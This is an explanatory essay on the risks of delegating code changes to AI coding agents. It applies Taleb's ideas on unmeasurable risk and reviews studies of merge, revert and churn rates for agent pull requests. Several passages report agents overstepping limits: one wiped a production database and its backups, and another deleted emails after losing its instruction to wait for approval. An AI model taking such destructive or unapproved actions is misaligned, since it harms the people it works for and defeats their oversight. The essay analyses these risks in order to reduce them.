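# Measurable and unmeasurable risk in delegating code changes to AI coding agents

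## What does an engineer risk by handing a code change to an AI agent?

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a software task by itself. An engineer describes what the software should do differently, and the agent reads the relevant files, edits them, runs commands and submits its proposed edits, which together are called a change. Earlier AI tools completed a line or suggested a function while the engineer typed, so the engineer could read each suggestion as it appeared. With an agent, the engineer hands over the whole job and may see nothing until the end. This can save a lot of time, but it can also do damage, and good records exist for some kinds of damage and hardly any for others.

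The loosest form of delegation is called vibe coding. *When the Vibes Are Off* (Kemper, 2025) describes Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, as heralding an era in which people develop software entirely by prompting an AI. *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (Thomas, 2026) points out that people who work this way often do not intend any human to read the code. Delegation also includes cases where an engineer hands a task to an agent and reads every line that comes back.

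### From request to production

Suppose an online shop's customers complain that the discount code SPRING works in capitals but fails in lower case, and an engineer asks an agent to fix it. The agent searches the codebase, the files that make up the shop's software, for the place that compares what the customer typed with the list of valid codes. It edits that comparison to ignore capitalization. Then it runs commands to start a copy of the shop and try a code, reads the error messages and edits again. Most codebases come with tests, small programs that run part of the software and compare the result with an expected one. The agent runs these too, usually several times, until they pass. Depending on its settings, it may also stop to show a permission prompt, a request for a person to approve one action before the agent takes it.

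Next the agent opens a pull request, which submits the change for review. The pull request shows the lines the agent removed and added, and the agent's description of the change. Automatic checks run the tests again on a clean machine, and other programs may scan for known security mistakes. A colleague, another AI system, or both then read the change. If they approve it, someone merges it into the main codebase. Finally, the company deploys the new version by copying it to production, the machines that serve real customers. If something goes wrong there, engineers can usually revert the change by restoring the old lines and deploying again.

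Agents now do long stretches of this work alone. *Vibe coding in prod*, a talk at Anthropic's Code w/ Claude event in May 2025, put the length of task that AI could do at about an hour, doubling every seven months. At that rate, it would reach roughly six hours by December 2026, but the strongest agents of late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. During a task that long, an agent can run a great many commands before anyone looks, and the resulting pull request may be longer than a reviewer has time to read closely.

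### Two places where harm can start

Suppose the shop had also issued a code spelled "Spring", which gives staff half off. Once the agent's edit makes the shop ignore capitals, the two codes become the same, and customers who type the public one get the staff discount. The tests pass because nobody wrote one that used both codes. The reviewer sees a two-line edit that does what the engineer asked. If 200 customers a day use the code and each gets $20 more off than intended, the shop loses $4,000 a day until someone notices.

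The harm from a finished change depends partly on detectability, meaning how likely people are to notice a fault and how soon. Customers complain within minutes if a checkout page crashes but not if a discount is too generous, so the shop may not learn about the discount error until its accountant finds it.

Suppose the shop's tests begin by emptying whatever database they connect to, so that each run starts clean. Most machines connect to a practice database, but a forgotten setting on this engineer's laptop points to the real one. The agent runs the tests, as it should, and deletes the shop's order history. This happens before any pull request exists. The change the agent later submits may be flawless, and a reviewer could approve it without learning that the data was lost. A human engineer could make the same mistake, but an agent may run the command without the unease that makes a person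 check the setting first.

An agent can also do damage while it is working, which reviewing the finished code cannot prevent. Adobe's *3 Risk Checks for Developers Before Vibe Code Becomes a Production Problem* (2026) reports that, according to PocketOS, the company's coding agent wiped its production database and backups in seconds, causing an outage of more than 30 hours. Telling the agent to ask first isn't reliable protection, because it may not follow the instruction. Adobe also relays a report that a Meta security researcher's AI agent deleted emails after "losing" the instruction to wait for approval. That agent was handling email, but a coding agent could fail in the same way. A password that doesn't give the agent permission to delete anything works whether or not the agent follows its instructions.

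Tests and review can catch a faulty change before it reaches customers, but they can't stop an action the agent has already taken. Reverting a change restores the old code but not deleted data. Some changes carry both risks because they include a script that reorganises the company's stored data during deployment. A fault in that script goes through review like any other code, but if reviewers miss it, the script can destroy records just as a bad command can.

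### Putting numbers on it

Risk here means both the probability of a loss and its size. For the finished change, the probability of a loss is the escape probability, the chance that the change is faulty and nobody catches the fault before it does harm. If 5% of changes are faulty and tests and review catch 80% of those, the escape probability is 1%. For the agent's actions, the probability of a loss is the chance that a command does serious damage during the task. The size of the loss depends on the blast radius, which is how much a single fault or action can damage.

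The average loss per task is e × L + q × D, where e is the escape probability, L is the average loss when a fault escapes, q is the chance of a destructive action during the task, and D is the loss that action causes.

For the shop, let L be $12,000, the loss from three days of the wrong discount. The engineers can estimate e by counting how many of their last 1,000 agent-written changes needed repair after release. If they find ten, e is about 1%, and the true rate is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%. The first term is therefore about $120 a task, and plausibly between $60 and $220. That estimate is precise enough to compare with the hours of work the agent saves. A fair comparison would also subtract the cost of the mistakes engineers make when they write such changes by hand.

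The second term, by contrast, is hard to estimate. Let D, the cost of losing the order history for good, be $5 million. If q is one in a million, the term adds $5 a task and hardly matters. If q is one in 10,000, it adds $500 and outweighs everything else. The engineers can't tell from the shop's records which case they are in. Even at one in 10,000, a run of 1,000 tasks would pass without a disaster about nine times in ten, so the engineers should expect a clean history either way. D is also a guess, since the shop has never lost its order history and might not survive losing it.

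A risk is measured when someone has estimated its probability and loss from data that apply to the case at hand, as the shop can do for its escaped faults. If the shop has the records but has never counted the faults, the risk is unmeasured, and an afternoon's work would be enough to measure it. A risk is unmeasurable when no obtainable data would allow an estimate precise enough for the decision. The risk of a wiped database seems unmeasurable, at least while the agent can reach the real database.

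### Cabral's rule for delegating

In a short post, *Taking the right kind of vibe-coding risk*, the software engineer Nadeesha Cabral applies a saying of Nassim Taleb's to coding agents. Taleb is a former derivatives trader who writes about rare and extreme events. Cabral argues that people take risks they cannot measure, and that the acceptable level of risk depends on the context. The post gives two conditions for delegating work to an agent. An error should have either negligible consequences or a negligible probability, and the agent's output should be easy to check.

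The first condition follows from the arithmetic above, because a product is small when either factor is small enough. An engineer can often establish that an error would do little harm by looking at what the software is for and what the agent can reach. It is harder to establish that an error is very unlikely, because that takes a track record, and one of ordinary length provides little evidence about rare disasters, as the example of the shop's 1,000 quiet tasks showed.

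That may be why the standard examples of safe vibe coding nearly all involve code whose failure would matter little, so they don't depend on an especially reliable agent. *Vibe Coding*, an entry on programmer Martin Fowler's website, recommends the practice for applications people build for their own use, and for disposable software and prototypes. The speaker in *Vibe coding in prod* lists video games and side projects, where a bug does little harm. Cabral's own uses include tests written as temporary scaffolding, which never reach a customer.

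Cabral's point about context also explains why the same code can be fine in one place and reckless to use in another. Adobe calls a vibe-coded prototype a learning tool when it runs in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from everything else, but warns that "a vibe-coded prototype connected to company systems is a liability." *Vibe Coding* likewise finds the risk considerable where many people use the software or where it has access to sensitive information. The discount fix would be harmless in a student's imitation shop, since it becomes expensive only when there are real customers and a real staff code.

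The second condition, ease of checking, lowers the escape probability. An agent that is often wrong may still be worth using if its errors are obvious at a glance, as when a chart has the wrong axis. But a change can look easier to check than it is. The discount fix was two lines long, but its fault lay in the shop's list of codes, which the reviewer had no reason to open. Checking the output also doesn't show what the agent did while producing it, so the agent could empty a database even during a task whose output is easy to check. An engineer who applies Cabral's rule therefore has to consider separately how much harm an error could do in the code and in everything the agent can touch while writing it.

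### Where the saying comes from

In the post, Cabral uses the saying to criticize people for taking risks they cannot measure. The version attributed to Taleb elsewhere is advice. *Let us find what risks we can measure*, an entry on the quotation site Quotewise, quotes Taleb as urging people to identify the measurable risks and adding that "these are the risks we should be taking". Quotewise gives no book, lecture or date for the line, and a non-exhaustive search for its wording found no primary source, so the attribution to Taleb is unconfirmed.

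The difference in wording matters because an engineer can accept a criticism of unmeasurable risks and still decide what to do about them, whereas following the advice literally means choosing tasks by whether their risks can be measured. That is a poor guide on its own. If a shop knew that one in five agent-written changes broke its checkout, the risk would be well measured, but the shop would have good reason to stop. Nobody has measured the chance that an agent will ruin a weekend project, but an engineer can reasonably delegate one anyway because little is at stake.

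Taleb's documented writing handles both cases better than the stray quotation does. In *Report on the Effectiveness and Possible Side Effects*, his 2011 written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Taleb held that no one can measure the risk of rare, extreme events in finance. His *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) recommends changing one's exposure to such events instead of trying to estimate them, and allows risky decisions where the maximum loss is bounded. Cabral's condition about negligible cost is closer to that position than to the saying. An engineer who gives the agent a throwaway copy of the order history, and no access to the original, does not need to know how likely the agent is to wipe that copy.

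## What did Taleb mean by risks that cannot be measured?

Taleb advises people to change their exposure to rare disasters because he thinks data can't show how often such disasters will strike or how bad they will be. He made this argument for general readers in *The Fourth Quadrant* (Taleb, 2008), published that September as the American banking system was failing. He sorts decisions by whether the size of the outcome matters to the person deciding and how extreme outcomes can get. Statistical methods work for most combinations of the two, and his claim that certain risks can't be measured applies to only one.

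### Payoffs and tails

A payoff is what someone gains or loses from an outcome. Taleb calls a payoff simple when it depends only on whether the outcome happens, and complex when it also depends on the outcome's size. A bet on which team wins a soccer game has a simple payoff, since a 5–0 win pays no more than a 1–0 win. An investor's payoff is complex, so an investor can be right 99% of the time and still go broke on the remaining 1%. An engineer's records include both kinds. A reviewer either rejected a pull request or didn't, while an outage may have cost $50 or $5 million.

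Outcomes also differ in their tails, the extreme ends of their range. Human weight has thin tails, so adding the heaviest person alive to a group of 1,000 barely changes the group's total weight. Wealth has fat tails. If Bill Gates joined the same group, he would hold nearly all of its wealth.

When a quantity has thin tails, as human lifespan does, extreme cases are fairly predictable once they have begun. A woman who reaches 79 can expect about ten more years of life, and one who reaches 90 can expect 4.7. In wars, the expected number of further deaths grows as the death toll rises. Taleb estimates that a war that has killed more than 5 million people should end up killing 10 million or more, and one that has killed more than 500 million should kill at least a billion.

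A forecaster can therefore predict an event correctly and still misjudge its size. In *Separating the Verbalistic from the Mathematical in Risk and Decisions*, Taleb gives the example of the bank Morgan Stanley, which foresaw the subprime mortgage crisis but prepared for a small drop and lost billions when the crisis went deeper. Taleb also proves that yes-or-no outcomes have thin tails even when the events behind them don't. Each trial can add at most one to a count, so no single trial can dominate the total. In 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the chance of getting 750 heads or more is below one in a billion billion. For the same reason, an engineer who counts rejected changes soon gets a stable rate if rejections are fairly common, but that rate doesn't measure how much damage each failure did.

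### The four quadrants

Combining the two properties gives four quadrants, shown here with examples from software.

| | Thin tails | Fat tails, or nobody knows |
|---|---|---|
| Simple payoff | First quadrant: will a reviewer reject this change? | Second quadrant: will there be any outage this month, whatever its size? |
| Complex payoff | Third quadrant: how many hours will engineers spend correcting rejected changes? | Fourth quadrant: how much will a destructive command cost? |

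The numbering follows the 2008 essay. A 2009 paper that Taleb attached to his congressional testimony swaps the second and third quadrants, but the fourth is the same in both.

"Nobody knows" belongs in the right-hand column because Taleb deliberately treats unknown tails as fat. His reason, given in the 2009 paper, is that people easily mistake a fat tail for a thin one, because a process that behaves well for years and then produces one enormous loss looks thin-tailed until the loss. The opposite mistake is rarer and does less damage.

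Taleb accepts using the best available model in the first three quadrants. In the fourth, he thinks having no model is better than having just any model, and that the sensible course is to get out of the quadrant. A decision-maker usually can't change how often extreme events happen but can limit the losses by borrowing less, holding spare capital or buying insurance. The equivalent for a coding agent is to limit what it can destroy.

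Taleb also puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that something is safe. A person can refuse a glass of water without evidence that it is poisonous. Likewise, an engineer can deny an agent access to the order history without proof that the agent will delete it. The absence of such an incident so far doesn't prove that access is safe.

In his 2011 testimony, Taleb used this argument against the Office of Financial Research, a new government body meant to help regulators track risk across the financial system. He objected to the word "measure" because a future loss, unlike a table that a carpenter measures, does not exist. Central banks had thousands of PhDs and access to all kinds of information, yet they missed the crisis of 2007–2008. Taleb argued that even with the right model, a tiny error in one input could make the estimated probability of an extreme event too low by a factor of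 nearly a trillion.

### What a quiet record can show

The essay's best-known illustration is a turkey that is fed every day for 1,000 days. Each meal strengthens the statistical case that humans care about its welfare. On day 1,001, when it has more evidence of its safety than ever before, the turkey is killed. A friend of Taleb's made the same mistake by buying a package of subprime loans with borrowed money, reasoning that 30 years of history showed the trade was safe.

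The turkey is an example of what Taleb calls the inverse problem. People observe events, never the probabilities that produced them, and many different sets of probabilities could have produced the same events. Those sets can imply very different futures. The problem is worse for rare events. Taleb suggests that estimating the frequency of something that happens once every 1,000 days might take 3,000 days of data, and that something that happens once every 5,000 days might take 15,000 or more. Even that much data gives only a rough estimate. If three events occur in 3,000 days, the true rate could plausibly be anything from once in 340 days to once in 4,800.

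For a record with no failures at all, statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. Let p be the chance that any one trial fails. If the trials are independent, the chance that n of them in a row succeed is (1 − p)^n. The question is how large p could be before a clean record would be surprising, and by convention "surprising" means a chance of less than 5%. So:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

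When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

After 1,000 clean changes, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. A company that merges 5,000 changes a year could have that record and still average 15 incidents a year, though the true number may well be zero. If one of the 1,000 changes had failed, the bound would be about 0.47%.

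The online shop described earlier couldn't tell whether its agent's chance of a destructive action was one in 10,000 tasks or one in a million. At 5,000 tasks a year, the shop would need six years, or 30,000 tasks, without a destructive action to lower the upper bound to one in 10,000. It would need 600 years to lower it to one in a million.

The bound also assumes that the next trial has the same chance of failure as those already counted. The turkey could have applied the rule of three correctly and put its daily chance of slaughter below 0.3%, but it wrongly assumed that the day before Thanksgiving would be like any other.

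Software teams often break this assumption. When a company moves to a new model, its record of 1,000 clean changes comes from the old one. The new model may well be better on average, but it can fail in ways the old one didn't. A new codebase causes the same problem. An agent may have behaved perfectly in a codebase where the tests always ran against a practice database, but that is little evidence of how it will behave in one where a forgotten setting points the tests to the real database.

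Sometimes most of the trials aren't relevant to the risk in question. If only 40 of the 1,000 tasks involved a database, the bound for database tasks is 3/40, or 7.5%. Trials are also not independent when their outcomes share a cause. An agent that misunderstands one of the company's naming conventions may repeat the error in 200 changes, and those changes then provide about as much information as one.

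After a few months without incidents, engineers may also hand over bigger jobs and approve permission prompts faster, making the next task riskier than the tasks already on record. Taleb (1997) argued similarly in *Against Value-at-Risk* that traders in financial markets adjust after each crisis, so the next big loss won't resemble the last.

Some losses never enter the records. Companies destroyed by a disaster contribute no data, so the survivors' history looks safer than it was. Other losses fall outside what people were counting. Taleb points out that the largest losses in Las Vegas had nothing to do with gambling, and that one arose from the kidnapping of a casino owner's daughter. The statistician R. Lund, in a review excerpted in MacTutor's *Reviews of Taleb's Black Swan*, granted the point but asked what the casino was modelling and what its data represented. The same question applies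 to engineers' records. A log of rejected pull requests, for instance, leaves out the commands an agent ran while it worked.

### How bad could a loss be?

Suppose the shop did somehow learn how often its agent would do something destructive. It would still need the average cost, and with fat tails an average is very hard to pin down. The simplest model of a fat tail is the Pareto distribution, which has a minimum loss, m, and a tail exponent, a. The chance that a loss exceeds some amount x is (m/x)^a, so a smaller exponent means a fatter tail. As long as a is greater than 1, the mean loss is:

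m × a/(a − 1)

If the minimum loss m is $1,000, the mean loss is 3m, or $3,000, when a is 1.5, and 11m, or $11,000, when a is 1.1. At a = 1 the mean is infinite. In practice, the average of the recorded losses never settles down, because eventually a loss occurs that is big enough to raise it again.

Ordinary incidents would hardly help the shop tell these cases apart. The median loss is about $1,590 when a is 1.5 and $1,880 when a is 1.1. The difference is in the tail, where about one incident in 32,000 costs more than $1 million when a is 1.5, compared with one in 2,000 when a is 1.1. At 1.1, the worst 1% of incidents account for roughly two-thirds of all the money lost.

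Suppose the shop had records of 30 destructive incidents and estimated a at 1.3. The usual margin of error would run from about 0.8 to 1.8, so the mean loss could be anything from about $2,300 to infinity. (A shop with 30 destructive incidents behind it also has more urgent problems than statistics.)

Taleb had the same difficulty with far more data. The 2009 paper uses decades of daily prices for 43 market variables, including stock indices, currencies and metals. Across more than 40,000 estimates of the tail exponent, the average error was greater than 1. Even a smaller error could multiply the expected loss beyond a given threshold more than tenfold. Ordinary price swings in one period predicted ordinary swings in the next, but very large falls in one year were of little use in predicting the size of falls in the following year. If software behaves similarly, a company can use this quarter's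 minor bugs to forecast next quarter's, but not to predict how large its next disaster will be.

### Knight's two categories and a third

The economist Frank Knight made a related distinction nearly 90 years before Taleb's essay. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they can't. A business with many similar ventures can treat the measurable kind as a running cost because the losses arrive at a fairly steady average rate. It can't budget for the other kind this way. Paul Davidson, an economist whose 2010 paper MacTutor excerpts, considers Taleb's argument equivalent to Knight's because both concern limits on what people know. Davidson contrasts them with John Maynard Keynes, who thought the uncertainty lay in the world itself.

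Taleb also considers payoffs, which makes his version more practical. Under Knight's scheme, the chance that an agent will ruin a weekend project and the chance that it will wipe a company's database are both uncertainty, but only the second calls for much caution.

Knight's two categories also omit risks that could be measured but haven't been, such as the revert rate at a company that has the records but has never checked them. Measuring a risk requires knowing the size of the loss as well as its probability. A company that knows exactly how often its agents cause outages, but has no idea how much damage the next one will do, has measured only part of the risk.

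Whether a risk counts as unmeasurable depends on the decision and on how the agent is set up. An upper bound of 0.3% is enough to decide whether an agent may reformat a personal website, but it is useless to the shop, because with $5 million at stake it allows an expected loss of up to $15,000 a task. Once the agent has only a throwaway copy of the order history, the shop no longer needs the probability that it found hard to estimate.

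### From banks to software

The inverse problem is the same for code changes as for finance, because it depends only on how rare the event is. 1,000 trials without a failure support the same upper bound on the failure rate whether the trials are trading days or pull requests.

The evidence on fat tails is harder to apply to software failures. Taleb's data are market prices. The 2008 essay extends the claim to surges on electricity grids, and the 2009 paper suggests applying the same thinking to the design of the internet, but neither tests it on the costs of software failures. Such a test would need loss records from many companies, including those that went out of business.

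Still, there is reason to expect a wide spread of losses, because the same delete command might remove one practice record or ten years of orders, depending on where it runs. Nothing about the command gives the damage a typical size, as biology does for people's weight. A company can't lose more than it is worth (though its customers may lose more on top), so the mean loss can't be infinite, but a single loss could still take the whole company. Until better data exist, Taleb's policy of treating unknown tails as fat seems right for any agent that can reach systems the company depends on.

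In *Against Value-at-Risk*, Taleb argues that people could have foreseen some famous financial disasters without probability theory, because the disasters came from extreme leverage, meaning too much borrowed money. Leverage can be calculated with simple arithmetic. A trader who invests ten times what they own goes bankrupt if prices fall 10%. Engineers can likewise find out what a coding agent could delete by checking which systems its password opens, without knowing how often agents misbehave. They also have an advantage over bankers, because they can copy a database for very little money, whereas a bank can't make a spare copy of its loans.

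### Can't a Bayesian always name a probability?

Bayesian statisticians treat a probability as a degree of belief, which they update as evidence comes in. On this view, any risk can be given a probability. An engineer who lets an agent work with the order history has already judged that disaster is unlikely enough for the risk to be worth what the agent saves, and might as well put a number on that judgment.

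The difficulty is that the number depends partly on what people believed before they saw the data. Suppose three engineers at the shop hold different beliefs before they look at its 1,000 clean tasks. The first considers every possible failure rate equally likely. The second starts as if they had already seen one failure in 10,000 tasks, and the third as if they had seen one in a million. All three then update on the same record and calculate an expected loss using the $5 million figure.

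| Starting belief | Estimated chance per task after 1,000 clean tasks | Expected loss per task |
|---|---|---|
| Any rate equally likely | 1 in 1,002 | about $5,000 |
| One failure in 10,000 tasks | 1 in 11,000 | about $455 |
| One failure in 1 million tasks | 1 in 1,001,000 | about $5 |

Each engineer has reasoned correctly, yet their answers differ by a factor of 1,000. The record barely changed the second and third engineers' estimates, so their final numbers mostly reflect what they believed at the start. A Bayesian can reasonably reply that stating a belief openly is better than hiding it, and that good grounds for a starting belief may come from outside the record, such as from knowing how the agent's permissions work. But without such grounds, writing down a probability doesn't measure the risk.

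Gelman (2009), in *Dennis Lindley's and Christian Robert's reviews of The Black Swan*, usually sides with his fellow Bayesian Dennis Lindley on statistics but disagrees with him about Taleb's book, which Gelman valued for its ideas and stories. Gelman holds that no model is ever true in the fields he has worked on. A statistician can find where the data depart from the model and then change the model. This works well for faults that turn up every week, but for a disaster that happens once in a decade, the data depart from the model only when the disaster happens.

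William Briggs, another statistician, objects in *The limits of statistics* that Taleb confuses estimating an event's probability with weighing its consequences. He argues that the probability doesn't depend on the consequences, and that decision analysis already exists to combine the two. Briggs is right that they are separate quantities, but the consequences determine how accurate the probability has to be. An error of one in 10,000 is trivial when a failure costs $20, but not when it costs $5 million.

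Briggs also thinks people often see power laws, the family of fat-tailed distributions that includes the Pareto, where there are none. The essay's answer is that its argument would hold without power laws but would take longer to state. That is true for the inverse problem, but it is less convincing for the size of losses, where the range of possible averages depends heavily on which tail shapes one considers plausible.

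### Is a rough estimate better than none?

Risk managers tend to have a more practical complaint, that they need some number to work with. Much of this dispute has concerned value at risk, or VaR, which banks use to summarise how much they might lose. A one-day VaR of $1 million at 99% means that losses should stay within $1 million on 99 days out of 100. Taleb objects that it doesn't show how large the loss might be on the other day, when it could be $10 million or $100 million.

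*VaR as an Altimeter* (Zumbach, 2007) compares value at risk (VaR) to a plane's altimeter, which can be off by 100 meters after a five-hour flight. Every plane still carries one, and pilots correct for the error by looking out of the window. *The Strange Death of Risk Management* (Elfenbein, 2009) quotes a journalist who found that most risk experts likewise saw a lot of value in managing risk 99% of the time, even imperfectly.

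Actuaries have a harder problem, because an insurer can't sell a policy without pricing it. Mills (2010), in *Should Actuaries Get Another Job*, accepts much of Taleb's criticism and adds an embarrassing example from the profession's history, in which Medicare's 1990 costs were 7.39 times the original projection. Mills recommends that actuaries keep making estimates but publish their track record and a range around each figure, and limit the largest payouts where they can. An insurer that limits each claim can still fail if many large claims arrive together.

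Taleb replies that a bad number does harm because people take more risk when they have a risk figure, even one they know is unreliable. The 2011 testimony cites psychological experiments in support. In one, German judges rolled dice before sentencing, and those who rolled a high number gave sentences 50% longer. In an investment experiment, people given a complicated formula took more risks than people given a simple one with the same answer.

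These experiments show that irrelevant numbers and impressive mathematics can sway people, but not that a rough, relevant estimate leaves people worse off than no estimate. The evidence from banking is also limited. *VAR "not to blame" for 1998 crisis, says leading academic* (2002) reports on a study by Philippe Jorion, VaR's leading academic defender, who found no evidence that risk systems built on VaR destabilise the financial system. His study concerned market turmoil, though, and didn't test whether a reassuring figure leads an individual trader to take more risk.

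With coding agents, the danger Taleb describes in his reply would arise if a manager saw "99.7% safe" on a dashboard and gave the agent access to production, when the figure came from 1,000 changes that didn't involve production. Wording can mislead people even when the number is right. Taleb reports experiments, run with the psychologist Dan Goldstein, in which people took more risk when they heard that a loss would happen "once every thirty years" than when they heard "3% a year", which is practically the same. Similarly, an agent that causes one disaster in 10,000 tasks would average one every two years at 5,000 tasks a year, though the rate per task sounds remote.

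In 1997, Taleb wanted risk managers to list possible crises and what each would cost, without assigning probabilities. He later grew wary of such lists too. In a 2008 interview quoted in *Taleb on the Limitations of Risk Management* (2008), he complains that people overestimate the scenarios they examine and neglect the rest. A list can still be useful to an engineer if it starts from what the agent can reach, because the engineer can check that. The shop's list would begin with the order history. If the agent deletes it, the shop loses $5 million, or an hour's work if there is a good copy.

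## Which risks of agent-written changes have been measured?

Engineers can estimate how often agents' changes fail if failures are fairly common and someone records them. Projects on GitHub, a website that hosts many open-source codebases, keep public records of which pull requests they merged, which changes they reverted and what reviewers wrote. Much of the research on agents draws on one collection of these records. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026), in *AIDev*, assembled 932,791 pull requests that five agents had submitted by August 1, 2025. Many studies use a smaller part of it, 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 of the more popular repositories. (A repository is a codebase together with its history.)

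Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, compared this subset with 4,027 human pull requests, making 37,623 in all, and followed the merged ones for 90 days. The human pull requests came from 810 of the same repositories and the same months, December 2024 to July 2025, with a limit on how many any one project could contribute. The match is incomplete because only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests came from those 810 repositories, and the revert rates also include those from other repositories.

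In the table, the merge rates come from dividing merged by submitted pull requests, and the other figures are Kraishan's.

| Author | Pull requests | Merged | Reverted within 90 days | Median lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 83% | 6.1% | 63 |
| Devin | 4,827 | 54% | 14.5% | 61 |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43% | 12.5% | 76 |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% | 11.4% | 96 |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% | 10.5% | 495 |
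| Human | 4,027 | 76% | 11.5% | 52 |

These agents are well over a year old. Their successors are much more capable, but people also give them harder tasks, so today's rates could be higher or lower.

### What does a merge show?

Projects merged 71% of the agents' pull requests, not far below the human rate. Codex submitted about two-thirds of the agents' pull requests, so the average for AI agents in this dataset mostly reflects Codex. Without Codex, the agents' rate falls to 51%.

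Part of the difference may come from whose account submits the work. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, notes that Codex pull requests appear under the developer's own account, while Copilot and Devin use bot accounts. A developer may discard Codex's bad attempts before anyone else sees them. This can't explain the whole difference, because Claude Code also works through developers' accounts and had a merge rate of only 59%.

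Agent pull requests are often rejected for reasons that have little to do with danger. Ehsani and colleagues, whose work Farrag summarizes, examined rejected agent pull requests by hand. Most had failed because reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other work or they didn't pass the automatic checks. These failures waste time but don't reach customers.

A merged change can still be unsound. Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) studied 1,210 merged pull requests in which agents had fixed bugs in Python code (*Beyond Bug Fixes*). They ran SonarQube, a program that searches code for known kinds of problem, on each codebase before and after the merge. In 190 cases, or 16%, the fix had introduced at least one new problem. Most of the new problems were "code smells", such as needless repetition, which make code harder to maintain but don't break it. SonarQube also flagged 48 new bugs and gave 41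 of them its highest severity. The most common bug was calling a function with the wrong number of inputs, which can crash the program when it reaches that line.

A single Cursor pull request contained 233 of the 1,190 problems that SonarQube found, about a fifth of the total. Most of the differences between agents disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the size of each change.

Cynthia and colleagues conclude that merging is not a reliable sign of quality. Their data show that reviewers let flawed changes through, but the study included no rejected changes, so it can't show how many worse ones the reviewers stopped. It also had no comparison with human-written bug fixes, so it doesn't show whether those are any cleaner.

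### How often do projects undo agents' changes?

A revert is better evidence of trouble, because someone decided that the code had to go. Kraishan compares the agents' revert rates with the human rate using odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For Codex and for people, the odds of a revert are:

Codex: 0.061 / 0.939 = 0.065

H: 0.115 / 0.885 = 0.130

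Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.50, where 1 would mean no difference. Devin's ratio was 1.31, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.11 to 1.54, so its changes fared worse than people's. The other three agents' results did not differ significantly from people's. For Claude Code, this is weak evidence that its changes do as well as people's, because the estimate rests on 267 merged pull requests and its interval runs from 0.60 to 1.36.

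An odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two probabilities when an event is rare, but it can be very different when the event is common. Codex's odds of a merge were 1.47 times the human odds, but its merge rate was only 1.08 times the human rate.

The revert rates are less certain than the comparisons between them. Kraishan looked for later commits (saved sets of edits) whose messages described a revert and that touched the file a pull request had changed most. This method could count the reversal of someone else's change to the same file, and it misses faults that a team fixed by writing new code.

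*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, reports much lower revert rates. Projects reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, 32% below the human rate, which implies a human rate of about 1.6%. Kraishan's human rate is seven times that. A pull request can contain several commits, which may account for some of the gap.

The choice matters when applying a figure elsewhere. For the online shop, where an escaped fault costs $12,000, an escape probability of 11.5% would mean an average loss of $1,380 per task, while 1.6% would mean $192. The shop's own count was ten faults in 1,000 changes, so neither rate describes it.

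The direction of the results is more consistent. The census found that OpenHands, which Kraishan's study didn't include, had a revert rate 34% above the human rate, so again some agents did better than people and some worse. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) covers one company's production code, including changes from early 2026, and found a revert rate about 0.9 times the human rate. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) found edits that might break other code relying on the edited part in 11.3% of agents' pull requests and 21.2% of human ones. Among changes that reviewers accepted, agents' changes generally don't seem to need undoing more often than people's.

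All these rates leave out faults that nobody noticed, such as the shop's discount error.

### Does agent-written code last?

Teams often repair code without reverting it, so researchers also measure churn, the amount of later editing. Kraishan divided the number of later commits to a pull request's most-changed file by the number of lines the pull request had changed. Claude Code had the lowest churn, with a median of 0.5 commits per 100 lines compared with 5.3 for people. Some of this gap comes from dividing by lines changed, because Claude Code's changes were about eight times as long as the others'. Five later commits amount to 10 per 100 lines after a 50-line change but 1 per 100 lines after a 500-line change.

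Researchers who tracked individual lines of code disagree about whether human code lasts longer than agents' code. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) describes several of their findings. Popescu and colleagues found that human code outlasted every agent's. Xia and Miller found no significant difference in how long lines lasted, but they found more bug-fixing edits to the agents' lines.

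Rahman and colleagues analyzed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in AIDev in 88 defensible ways to see how much the measured rate of later modification depends on method. For Devin, the method determined whether that rate was higher or lower than for human code. One pull request contained 42% of Devin's lines, and developers later modified only 5% of those. Developers modified Devin's code at 0.90 times the human rate when every line counted equally, and at 1.19 times the human rate when every pull request counted equally.

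Lines in the same repository also tend to change together, so they aren't independent trials. An analysis that treated them as independent found that developers modified Devin's code sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across repositories. Accounting for shared repositories reduced that to 3, no more than chance would produce. Comparisons within the same repositories found no difference, but only 31 repositories contained both Devin's code and human code, too few to detect a difference smaller than roughly threefold.

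The results were more consistent for agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly Copilot. Code from these agents lasted longer than human code in 24 of 44 analyses and less time in only one. When Rahman and colleagues applied Kraishan's churn measure to their own data and compared changes within the same repository, no agent's churn differed significantly from that of people. Kraishan's ranking of agents by churn may therefore partly reflect differences between the projects that use them.

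Long survival doesn't prove that code is good, because code that nobody uses can also last. Rahman and colleagues estimate that about one in four later edits to both agent-written and human-written code fixed a defect. People made 88% of the later commits that modified agents' code, so a team that delegates the writing still does most of the maintenance.

By contrast, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, as summarized by Rahman and colleagues, found that the odds of a separate pull request repairing the first one within 30 days were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people. *Will It Survive?* (2026) gives the agents' rate as 3.68%. Higher odds of repair are compatible with a low revert rate if teams prefer to patch agents' changes instead of removing them. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports that, within the same repository, an agent's pull request with ten times as many commits as another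 had 6.1 times the odds of needing a repair. An engineer can count the commits before merging, so a high count could serve as a warning sign. It may mean that the task was hard for the agent.

### Are agents' changes less secure?

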